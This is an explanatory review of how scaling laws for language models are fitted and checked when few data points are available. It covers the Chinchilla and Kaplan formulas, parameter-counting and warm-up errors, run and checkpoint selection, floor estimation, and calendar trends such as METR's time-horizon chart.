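# Checking scaling-law fits drawn from few data points: fitting methods, disclosure and replication

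## What a scaling law is and what it is used to predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from the model's size, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it. Developers use these formulas to plan training runs that they can afford only once. Forecasters draw a related curve, in which the capability of successive models rises with their release dates, and use it to predict when some future ability will arrive. In both cases, the predictions that matter lie outside the range of the data, often far outside, and depend on how many data points the analyst had and how the analyst handled them.

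Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, dates the modern study of scaling laws to 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues found in several domains that test loss falls as a power of the amount of training data. Theorists had often expected exponents of 1 or 1/2, but measured exponents are usually below 1/2, so extra data helps less than the theory suggested.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

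The size of a language model is its number of parameters, N, the adjustable numbers that training sets. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, counted in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual rule that ties the three together. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

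C ≈ 6ND.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this rule with a more detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count ranged from 1% lower to 10% higher than the rule's estimate.

In most scaling laws, performance means loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging over all the tokens in a text. A loss of 1.93 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 14.5% on the correct token.

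Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in each of N, D and C, as long as the other quantities did not limit performance. For model size the exponent was about 0.076, so doubling N multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether N started at a million parameters or a hundred million. Because each doubling reduces the loss by the same percentage, the power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the exponent is its steepness.

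A pure power law falls toward zero loss, which no real model can reach because text is not perfectly predictable. Later formulas therefore include a floor, E. On log-log axes, the reducible loss, L − E, then falls along a straight line, while the loss itself flattens as it nears the floor. The power law also does not hold at the start of the curve. Villalobos describes a typical curve as starting at the loss of random guessing, passing through a power-law region and flattening out at the floor.

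### The Chinchilla formula and the best use of a budget

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The paper fits the formula to more than 400 models and reports E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94. The form of the equation is older than the paper, and Villalobos credits it to Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues.

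Now suppose a developer has a fixed budget C. A larger model leaves fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). With this put into the formula, the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β.

The lowest loss lies where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying through by N turns that condition into

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

At the best split, in other words, a 1% larger model and 1% more data would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N gives

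N = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The rest of the compute budget goes to D, which grows as C^b, where b = α/(α+β). The rounded exponents above give a = 0.45, though the paper reports 0.46. With a = 0.45, ten times the compute calls for a model about 2.8 times larger and about 3.5 times as many tokens. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training a model with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Their model was a quarter of the size, trained on over four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

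Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it applies only to minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Companies train small models far past that ratio because small models are cheaper to run. The published constants also don't yield 20. At Chinchilla's own budget of about 5.9×10^23 FLOP, they put the optimum near 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which is more than 90 tokens per parameter. The research group Epoch AI, which tried to replicate the fit, also found the published estimates inconsistent with the ratio used for Chinchilla. The constants are still useful for arithmetic, but their exact values are not reliable.

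### What a small error in loss costs in compute

Along the line of best splits both penalties shrink at the same rate, so the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

L = E + K·C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.15,

where K is a constant. Tenfold compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the price of halving it as a factor of 2^(1/γ), which here means roughly 90 times the compute.

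An exponent this small makes compute very sensitive to loss. A 1% change in compute moves the reducible loss by only γ%, and turning that round gives the conversion between an error in loss and an error in compute:

Δ ln C ≈ ΔL / (γ × (L − E)).

The left side is in natural-log units, where 0.1 is about 10% and 0.69 is a factor of two. The approximation holds while ΔL is small next to the reducible loss. With the Chinchilla constants, the same error of 0.01 in loss has these consequences:

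| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Compute gap equal to a loss gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 6×10^18 | 1.40 | 5% |
| 5.9×10^23 | 0.24 | 31% |
| 1.8×10^26 | 0.10 | 92% |

The top row is the smallest fixed budget in the Chinchilla experiments, the middle row is Chinchilla itself, and the bottom row is a run 300 times larger. The total loss in the bottom row is about 1.79, and a forecast that misses it by little more than half a percent is off by nearly a factor of two in the compute needed to reach that loss. The floor is also an estimate. If it were 1.74 instead of 1.69, with the predicted loss and the exponent unchanged, the reducible loss in the bottom row would be 0.05, and the same forecast error would put the compute estimate off by more than a factor of three.

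### Extrapolating along scale and along the calendar

A developer trains a series of small models at increasing scales, fits a curve to their losses, and predicts the loss of a larger model built by the same recipe. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered such a forecast in advance for a run of 10^23 FLOP and came within 0.2% of the final loss. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. Under the Chinchilla constants, an error of that size would be equivalent to a difference of about 9% in compute, so the forecast was good on either measure. In the more famous case of OpenAI's GPT-4, scaling experiments with 0.1% of the model's compute were enough to predict its performance, according to Lockwood.

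Most people who rely on these predictions work at AI companies. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that a large model can typically be trained only once, so developers have to get its size and token count right beforehand. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) adds architecture to the choices that scaling laws inform, and Lockwood calls scaling laws the basis for sizing multi-billion-dollar supercomputers.

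Calendar extrapolation plots some measure of capability against release date. The best-known example uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors considers the slope more important than any single model's score. Over the long run, the horizon had doubled every six to seven months, and extending that trend unchanged put it at one working month (167 hours) in 2030.

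The METR chart has a wider audience. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, says it is arguably the indicator to follow for a policymaker who has time for only one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, traces influential forecasts of imminent superintelligence, including the AI 2027 scenario, to the same kind of data, and argues that they greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work. *How to game the METR plot* raises the suspicion that the chart has influenced large investment decisions, but acknowledges that its author has never been in the boardrooms.

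Safety commitments can also depend on the slope of a trend over calendar time. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that Anthropic itself uses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

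A curve fitted against compute can look like one fitted against date, but the two rest on different assumptions. An experimenter can set compute and hold the rest of the training setup fixed. Date is a proxy for spending, hardware, algorithms and data, which all changed together over the fitted period, so the trend continues only if their combined effect does.

### Why many runs can still be few data

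Mlodozeniec and Frei note that scaling ladders often consist of a few dozen runs. Even larger ladders provide few points for fitting how the best loss falls as compute grows. Of the four ladders they re-examine, one has 81 runs at seven compute budgets, another has 123 at nine, and another has 133 at ten. The runs within a budget show which model size is best for that budget, so each budget provides only one point for the loss curve. The 81-run ladder therefore provides seven points, and fitting a curve with a floor, a scale constant and an exponent leaves four degrees of freedom.

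The data can also be insufficient when every run has the same number of tokens per parameter. If D is always 20N and both exponents are 0.3, the two penalties combine into one, (A + 0.41·B)/N^0.3, and more runs at this ratio cannot determine A and B separately. For example, A = 400, B = 400 and A = 200, B = 891 give the same loss for every model trained at this ratio. At 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions of the reducible loss differ by about a fifth.

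Real exponents are not exactly equal, but they are close enough for the problem to persist, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove for four common formulas in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. Of the 24 published designs they could reconstruct, 13 failed their test for a sufficient spread of tokens-per-parameter ratios, including three that used only one ratio. Most of the failures were mild. Kricheli and colleagues describe them as leaving the division between N and D weakly determined, which does not make the fit useless. A forecast at the ladder's own ratio avoids this problem.

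Trends fitted against calendar dates rest on few models and few tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR data covering 228 tasks and 26 AI models, but only the best model at each date counts towards a frontier trend. Long tasks, which determine the newest models' scores, are even scarcer. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even if the 31 tasks were independent, a success rate near 50% measured on them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model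 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks estimated to take people far longer.

### The four stages of a fit

An analyst gets from training runs to a forecast in four stages. The first is to decide which runs or models to include and how to measure each of them. The second is to choose the curve's formula, including whether it has a floor. The third is to choose a fitting criterion, a rule that scores how badly a curve misses the data. In the fourth, a numerical routine (the optimiser) searches for the parameters with the best score. For the Chinchilla formula, Hoffmann and colleagues used the final losses of their runs, a curve with five parameters, a criterion that limits the influence of outliers, and a search from a grid of starting points. Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the work differently, with three stages for producing the data and one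 for all the fitting. They observe that the fitting stage is the one researchers have largely treated as routine.

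## Which training runs are used and how they are measured

A scaling-law fit depends on how researchers count a model's parameters, how they train the small models and which measurements they keep. Such choices led to the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, put the exponent at about 0.50. At 8.6×10^19 FLOP, the two laws give similar model sizes: 1.3 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and about 0.85 billion under Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's training budget of 5.88×10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's law gives about 820 billion parameters, while Chinchilla has 70 billion.

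Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and most developers lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Nobody tested this explanation for two years.

### Correcting the runs one at a time

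Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the suspected faults one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and measured the loss at 12 compute budgets, starting at 1.25×10^16 FLOP and doubling each time. They interpolated between the models to find the size with the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a power law to the 12 best sizes. The study used more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

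| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb (95% interval) | Best size at Chinchilla's budget, RefinedWeb | Best size at Chinchilla's budget, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 3 trillion (3–4 trillion) | 4 trillion (2–7 trillion) |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 787 billion (630–916 billion) | 695 billion (412 billion–1 trillion) |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 292 billion (249–355 billion) | 287 billion (171–435 billion) |
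| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 183 billion (152–240 billion) | 195 billion (116–326 billion) |
| Settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 77 billion (70–86 billion) | 99 billion (69–141 billion) |

Each row includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate. The exponent in the first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted exponent was 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 with a theoretical correction for having used too large a batch. The predicted sizes are extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, which is 23,000 times the largest budget in the data.

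The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Its size is the model's width times the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens here, so it makes up most of a small model and little of a large one. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their parameter counts, along with the embeddings, the table that turns input tokens into numbers. In Porian and colleagues' models, this omission shrinks the count by 94% for the smallest and 8% for the largest. The largest model has 174 times as many parameters as the smallest, but about 2,500 times as many by the shorter count. If the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow as C^0.5, where C is compute, that miscount alone makes the exponent for model size look like 0.60. It also makes small models seem to need less compute than they do, so the analyst picks too small a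 model as the best at low compute budgets, which raises the exponent further.

Warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. At Porian and colleagues' smallest compute budget, a model with 5 million parameters trains on only about 400 million tokens, so the run ends about a quarter of the way through the warm-up. Low budgets therefore favoured very small models, which could train on enough tokens to finish the warm-up. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

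Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, caused a similar problem. Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens left the best small models only a few hundred updates. To find better settings, Porian and colleagues ran 642 short training runs on models of up to 221 million parameters. The batch size they chose rises 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the learning rate falls by a factor of five. Tuning lowered the loss by as much as 0.5 at small budgets and made little difference at large ones. When small models train badly and large ones train well, the fitted curve overstates the benefit of scale, because better settings would have improved the small models without making them larger.

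Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann suspected was the cause of the discrepancy, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the setup that finally agreed with Hoffmann used no decay. Decay did lower the loss, though, and by more at larger budgets. A series of smaller runs at a constant learning rate can therefore be good enough for choosing a model's size but still mispredict the loss of a large model trained with decay.

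The quality of the fit did not reveal any of these faults. On RefinedWeb, Kaplan's setup had an R² (the share of variation the fitted line explains) of 0.999, slightly above the 0.997 of the fully corrected version. Its interval for the best model size was also narrow, but it was wrong by a factor of about 40. The intervals reflect random variation in the measured losses, so they did not capture these faults, which pushed every small model in the same direction.

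The loss curve gave a better warning of poorly chosen settings. Porian and colleagues also fitted a curve with a floor to the lowest loss at each budget, and only the curve fitted to the tuned runs extrapolated well. With the warm-up corrected but the settings untuned, the fitted floor was 3.23. A tuned model with 901 million parameters then reached a loss of 2.943, below that floor, using about three times the largest budget in the ladder. They suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen settings.

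They tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's own ratio, which could have biased the result toward Chinchilla's. They estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would move the exponent by less than 0.032, and further from Kaplan's value. Their runs were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. All three faults shrink with scale, so larger runs would have been less affected, but scaling ladders consist mostly of small runs.

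### An explanation from parameter counts alone

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the parameter count using little more than the two published papers. If a model's depth grows in step with its width, its non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width, while its embeddings grow only in proportion to the width. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of the rest:

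N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3),

where N is the non-embedding count and ω is about 47,500 for Hoffmann's models. Embeddings make up half of a model with roughly 10 million non-embedding parameters.

Pearce and Song substituted this relation into the Chinchilla formula to find the best model size in Kaplan's units. The result is no longer a power law, because the local exponent (the slope at one point of the curve) changes with scale. This exponent is β/(α/3 + β) for the smallest models and β/(α + β) for the largest, or 0.76 and 0.51 with the constants that Epoch AI obtained when it refitted Hoffmann's data (α = 0.348, β = 0.366). Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range, from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law to them. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's published ones. They also trained five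 tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways, getting an exponent of 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 with non-embedding parameters.

The two studies differ on how much the count matters. In Pearce and Song's analysis, it explains most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, it accounts for 0.13 of a fall of 0.34, and warm-up and tuning account for most of the rest. Some of the difference probably comes from the range of sizes, since Pearce and Song's simulation includes models that consist almost entirely of embeddings. Porian and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence of how much each factor contributes. They used about as much compute as Kaplan, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song used for their tiny models, and did not assume that the Chinchilla formula holds at every size. The two accounts are still compatible, since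 Porian and colleagues got 0.717 with tuned settings but the old count and warm-up, close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73.

Pearce and Song list seven later studies that leave out embeddings when counting parameters and three that include them, so the exponents in these studies are not directly comparable.

### How many models a fit needs

Few groups can afford 900 training runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, looked for the smallest set of models that still predicts well. They gathered training records for 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family they fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller models and compared its prediction with the largest model's losses late in training. They call five models "a safe bet", and the five can be small. Models closer in size to the target usually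 predict it better, but the effect is weak, and in one family a scaling law still worked for a model 34 times larger than any it was fitted to.

The best error Choshen and colleagues typically obtained was 4% of the loss. They consider this good enough for comparing designs, because they found no widely adopted modelling change whose reported benefit was smaller. But it is a large error for forecasting. Under the Chinchilla constants, missing Chinchilla's loss by 4% is equivalent to misjudging its compute by a factor of about 6 or 12, depending on the direction of the miss. Marin's forecast, which missed by 0.2%, came from a ladder built to the same recipe as the target, whereas Choshen and colleagues had to work with models that many groups had trained for their own purposes.

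Choshen and colleagues found that including checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, substantially improves a scaling-law fit and gives better predictions than using only the end of training. Researchers had often avoided checkpoints because, if the learning rate is due to fall later, a model halfway through a long run has a higher loss than one whose run was planned to end there. Many studies therefore train a separate model for every token count.

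Fits can exclude the earliest checkpoints, because loss often spikes or rises at the start of training. When Choshen and colleagues dropped checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, the prediction error for some models, including those in the OPT and Pythia families, fell from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Discarding this data is defensible because the same rule applies to every run and does not depend on whether a point fits the curve.

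Using more checkpoints does not replace training more models, because all the checkpoints from a bad run share its problem. A single anomalous model could spoil a fit, as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model did, and adding a larger model sometimes made a prediction worse. Cross-validation, which tests whether part of the data can predict the rest, did not identify the anomalous model.

Some of this variation comes from the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters, among other things. Choshen and colleagues cite differences of up to 3.5% in loss between runs that differ only in their seed. Porian and colleagues trained small models with seven seeds each and found much less variation. For RefinedWeb, they assumed a standard deviation of 0.002 for losses below 3, which is under 0.1%. For OpenWebText2, they assumed 0.01 at a loss of 3. Seed noise seems to depend on the data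 and the training setup, and an analyst who has not measured it cannot tell whether a run misses the curve because of its seed or because the curve is wrong.

Choshen and colleagues consider it wasteful to repeat each run to account for seed variation. They would use the same compute to train more models of different sizes, so that each new run gives information about both the effect of the seed and the curve. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing models, instead trains every model five times and calculates the loss from the averaged predictions. Averaged predictions usually have a lower loss than those of a single model, so a curve fitted this way describes groups of five models.

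### Selecting points from finished runs

After training, the analyst still chooses which results go into the fit. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice matters. They trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, varying their width and depth, and released more than 4,000 checkpoints. They then estimated the exponent for model size in two ways. The first fits a line through the models with the lowest loss for their compute. The second fits the Chinchilla formula to all the selected points and calculates the exponent from α and β.

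| Data used | Exponent from the lower edge | Exponent from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints from the main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Separate runs at half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Checkpoints after a final learning-rate decay | 0.597 | 0.699 |

Dropping the early part of training raised the lower-edge estimate of the exponent from 0.458 to 0.799. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that difference widens the gap between the recommended model sizes by a factor of ten. The estimate probably rose because the cut leaves small models only at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. After 120 billion tokens, a model with 50 million parameters has seen 2,400 tokens per parameter, far more than any sensible split of a compute budget would give it. The formula's estimate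 changes less because it uses every point, but on the full data it differs from the lower-edge estimate by 0.24, which is more than most of the selections changed either estimate.

Gemstones' varied model shapes may make its fits less stable than those from an ordinary ladder, so McLeish and colleagues repeated the exercise on Hoffmann's data. When they kept only five models, each matched to a Gemstones model of similar size and shape, the exponent rose from 0.513 to 0.612. The same reduction lowered the Gemstones exponent from 0.697 to 0.632. Five models meet Choshen and colleagues' rule of thumb, but that rule is for predicting loss, and a set of runs large enough for that can still be too small to determine how to divide a compute budget.

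Porian and colleagues saw smaller effects of the same kind. When they checked the fit on their eight lowest budgets, dropping the lowest two moved the exponent from 0.483 to 0.489 for the original measurements, and from 0.457 to 0.50 for their estimate of ideally tuned ones. Their loss curve was more sensitive. Adding one measurement to the fit lowered the estimated floor from 2.01 to 1.78, and adding another lowered it to 1.68. At Chinchilla's budget, the curve with the highest floor predicts a loss of about 2.40, and the curve with the lowest predicts about 2.25.

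The accuracy of a fit depends on the position of the runs as well as their number. *Skaling* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to a full grid of runs and to an L-shaped part of the same grid. The error on distant predictions is four times as large when the formula is fitted to the L-shaped part (9.82 against 2.46). Kricheli and colleagues describe a separate weakness of ladders that use a single ratio of tokens to parameters.

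### Errors that leave the Chinchilla result standing

The model sizes reported for the Chinchilla experiments also present a measurement problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the size of each of the 50 listed models from its width, depth and other dimensions. The standard formula gave a different parameter count from the reported one for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A modified formula, which gives the attention layers five blocks of parameters instead of the usual four, matched the reported count for 44 of them.

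Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling law with each of the three sets of parameter counts, and none of the law's five fitted constants changed significantly. The best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per model parameter. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by 1.2 with the reported counts and by 0.6 with the standard formula's counts, so the latter fit Chinchilla's claim of a constant ratio slightly better.

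They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what would break the result. Suppose every count is wrong by the same factor c. The size term of the formula can absorb the error completely, because

A/N^α = (A·c^α)/(cN)^α.

Miscounting every model's parameters by the same percentage changes A but not α, so the exponent for the best model size also stays the same. The best ratio of tokens to parameters shifts by roughly that percentage, so a 15% miscount would move a ratio of 20 by about 3.

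Adding a fixed number c to every parameter count distorts the fit more. Near a true size N, the apparent exponent becomes α·(N + c)/N, so an extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles it for a model of 42 million parameters but barely changes it for one of 16 billion. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million, the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. With β at Epoch AI's value of 0.366, the lowest α would give an exponent of 0.65 for the best model size as compute grows, and the best number of tokens per parameter would halve with every tenfold increase in compute. The highest α would give an exponent of 0.43, and the best number of tokens per parameter would grow by more than a third. Errors that make small models look smaller and large ones larger also change α. Random errors mostly widen the uncertainty.

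The 15% ambiguity did little harm to Hoffmann's conclusion because it was of broadly similar size across the models. The missing layer misled Kaplan because omitting it left out most of the parameters in the smallest models but few of those in the largest. A nearly proportional error can still matter in a long extrapolation. When Porian and colleagues included the compute used by attention, which raised their model sizes by a fairly even 10% to 21%, the exponent moved only from 0.497 to 0.505, but the predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget rose from 77 billion parameters to 94 billion.

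Schaeffer and colleagues found reassuring results for errors in the recorded sizes of models that Hoffmann and colleagues had already trained, but they left the losses and the selection of runs unchanged. A warm-up that is too long or a badly chosen batch size raises the losses, mainly for the smallest models, and recounting parameters cannot correct that.

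## The choice of curve and the estimate of its floor

After choosing and measuring the runs, the analyst must choose a formula for the curve. Several formulas can fit the same points closely but give very different predictions at a thousand times the compute, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about where improvement stops.

### The main candidates

In this table, x is the quantity the experimenter scales up (parameters, tokens or compute), and L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random.

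| Curve | Formula | Far beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A·x^−α | Loss falls towards zero |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A·x^−α | Loss levels off at E |
| Kaplan's coupled form | L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D | Loss falls towards zero if N and D both grow, and levels off if only one does |
| Broken power law, one break | L = E + b·x^−c₀·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f) | Loss approaches E with exponent c₀ + c₁ |
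| Sigmoid with a floor | (L − E)/(L₀ − L)^a = β·x^−c | Loss levels off at E |
| Power law in log accuracy | −ln Q = A/C^α | Accuracy Q approaches 100% |

Kaplan's coupled form has four constants, one fewer than the Chinchilla formula, because it has no floor. Its terms for model size (N) and data sit inside one bracket, so a larger model helps less when data are scarce. In the Chinchilla formula, a given increase in N removes the same amount of loss however much data there is.

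*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) joins several power laws into one smooth curve. When x is far below the break point d, the bracket is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. Far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), which changes the exponent to c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds a bracket and three constants. Unlike the other curves in the table, this one can fall, rise and fall again if it has two breaks, as the error of some models does when they grow.

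Sigmoids are S-shaped curves that level off at both ends. They suit benchmark scores, which often stay near chance until a model is good enough to answer some of the questions. The log-accuracy law is also S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and is steepest at an accuracy of about 37%.

### Three points and a floor

A power law with a floor has three unknown constants, so it can pass exactly through three points. Suppose the true curve is L = 1.8 + 1.2·x^−0.2 and a developer has runs at x = 1, 10 and 100, with losses of 3.000, 2.557 and 2.278.

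The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.443 and the second by 0.279. The floor cancels in these differences. What remains is a power law, so each drop is a fixed fraction r of the one before:

r = 0.279/0.443 = 0.631 = 10^−0.2.

The exponent is therefore 0.2. All later drops form a geometric series that sums to 0.279·r/(1 − r) = 0.478, and subtracting this from the last loss gives a floor of 1.80.

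Now suppose that the last run comes out 0.01 too high, at 2.288. The second drop shrinks to 0.269, r to 0.608, and the whole curve moves:

| Loss at x = 100 | Exponent | Floor | x needed for a loss of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.278 (true value) | 0.200 | 1.80 | 249,000 |
| 2.288 | 0.216 | 1.87 | 17.8 million |
| 2.268 | 0.185 | 1.72 | 43,000 |

Measuring the loss of one run less than half a percent too high raises the estimated compute needed for a loss of 1.9 about 70-fold. The same error in the other direction cuts the estimate to about a sixth. The target is 0.10 above the true floor but only 0.03 above the floor refitted with the high measurement, and each further reduction in loss takes more compute as the curve approaches its floor. The error has much less effect at a loss of 2.1, which the true curve reaches at about x = 1,000. The high measurement raises that estimate by only about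 half.

The fit with the higher floor also has the steeper exponent. A reader who compared only the exponents would conclude that the run with the worse loss used the better recipe.

Leaving out the floor does not avoid the problem. A pure power law through the last two points has an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.2. It reaches 1.9 at about x = 3,700 and drops below the true floor at about x = 11,000. The exponent is too small because the curve is fitted to the whole loss, including the floor, which scale cannot reduce. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the same bias in scaling laws for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. This bias is probably one reason Kaplan's exponent for model size, 0.076, is so much smaller than Chinchilla's 0.34.

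The spacing of the runs matters as much as their accuracy. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) derive the three-point formulas above and an approximation for the effect of noise on them. If each loss in the example has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimated exponent has a standard deviation of about 0.03. With the same noise but runs at x = 1, 2 and 4, that standard deviation rises to about 0.24, more than the exponent itself. Zhao and Ren use the formulas only to find starting values for a fit to all the runs.

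More runs help, but the floor remains uncertain if all of them are small. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent scaling laws, each fitted to 128 runs on models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agree well near the data and extrapolate successfully over one order of magnitude, but their estimated floors vary widely. Far beyond the data, comparing two model designs amounts to comparing two uncertain floors, so the paper advises against choosing a design by its extrapolated final loss.

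Even the Chinchilla runs determine the floor only loosely when the formula is more flexible. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits those runs with an eight-constant formula and estimates a floor of 1.46, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.88. That interval includes the value of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues published, but also values that would imply very different limits to progress.

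One remedy is to remove the floor, E, from the fit. *Skaling* pairs runs where one has a lower loss than the other and at least as many parameters and tokens, then fits only the difference between their losses, where E cancels. This reduces the Chinchilla formula's error on distant predictions from 2.46% to 0.79% on one grid of runs and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. The method also gives more weight to runs at the edges of the grid, and some of the gain comes from this side effect.

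### Judging a curve by runs outside the fit

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that researchers should choose a curve by how well it extrapolates. Researchers had usually reported the constants that best fitted their data and rarely checked them against data not used in the fit.

Their main example is an image model with 110 million parameters. They fitted power laws with a floor to its error rate after training on up to 500 million examples. Five curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were almost identical over that range, and the closest fit had an exponent of 0.24. The curve with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the results at one to two billion examples.

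Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then compared four curves: the pure power law, the power law with a floor, the sigmoid in the table above, and β(1/x + γ)^c, which levels off at βγ^c and is Kaplan's coupled form at a fixed model size. They proposed the sigmoid themselves. It becomes a power law with a floor when its constant a is zero, but it can also fit a curve that does not yet follow a power law. They fitted each curve to the lower half of a learning curve and measured its error on the upper half. The tests covered 72 image-classification tasks, 5 translation models, 5 language models and 10 other language tests.

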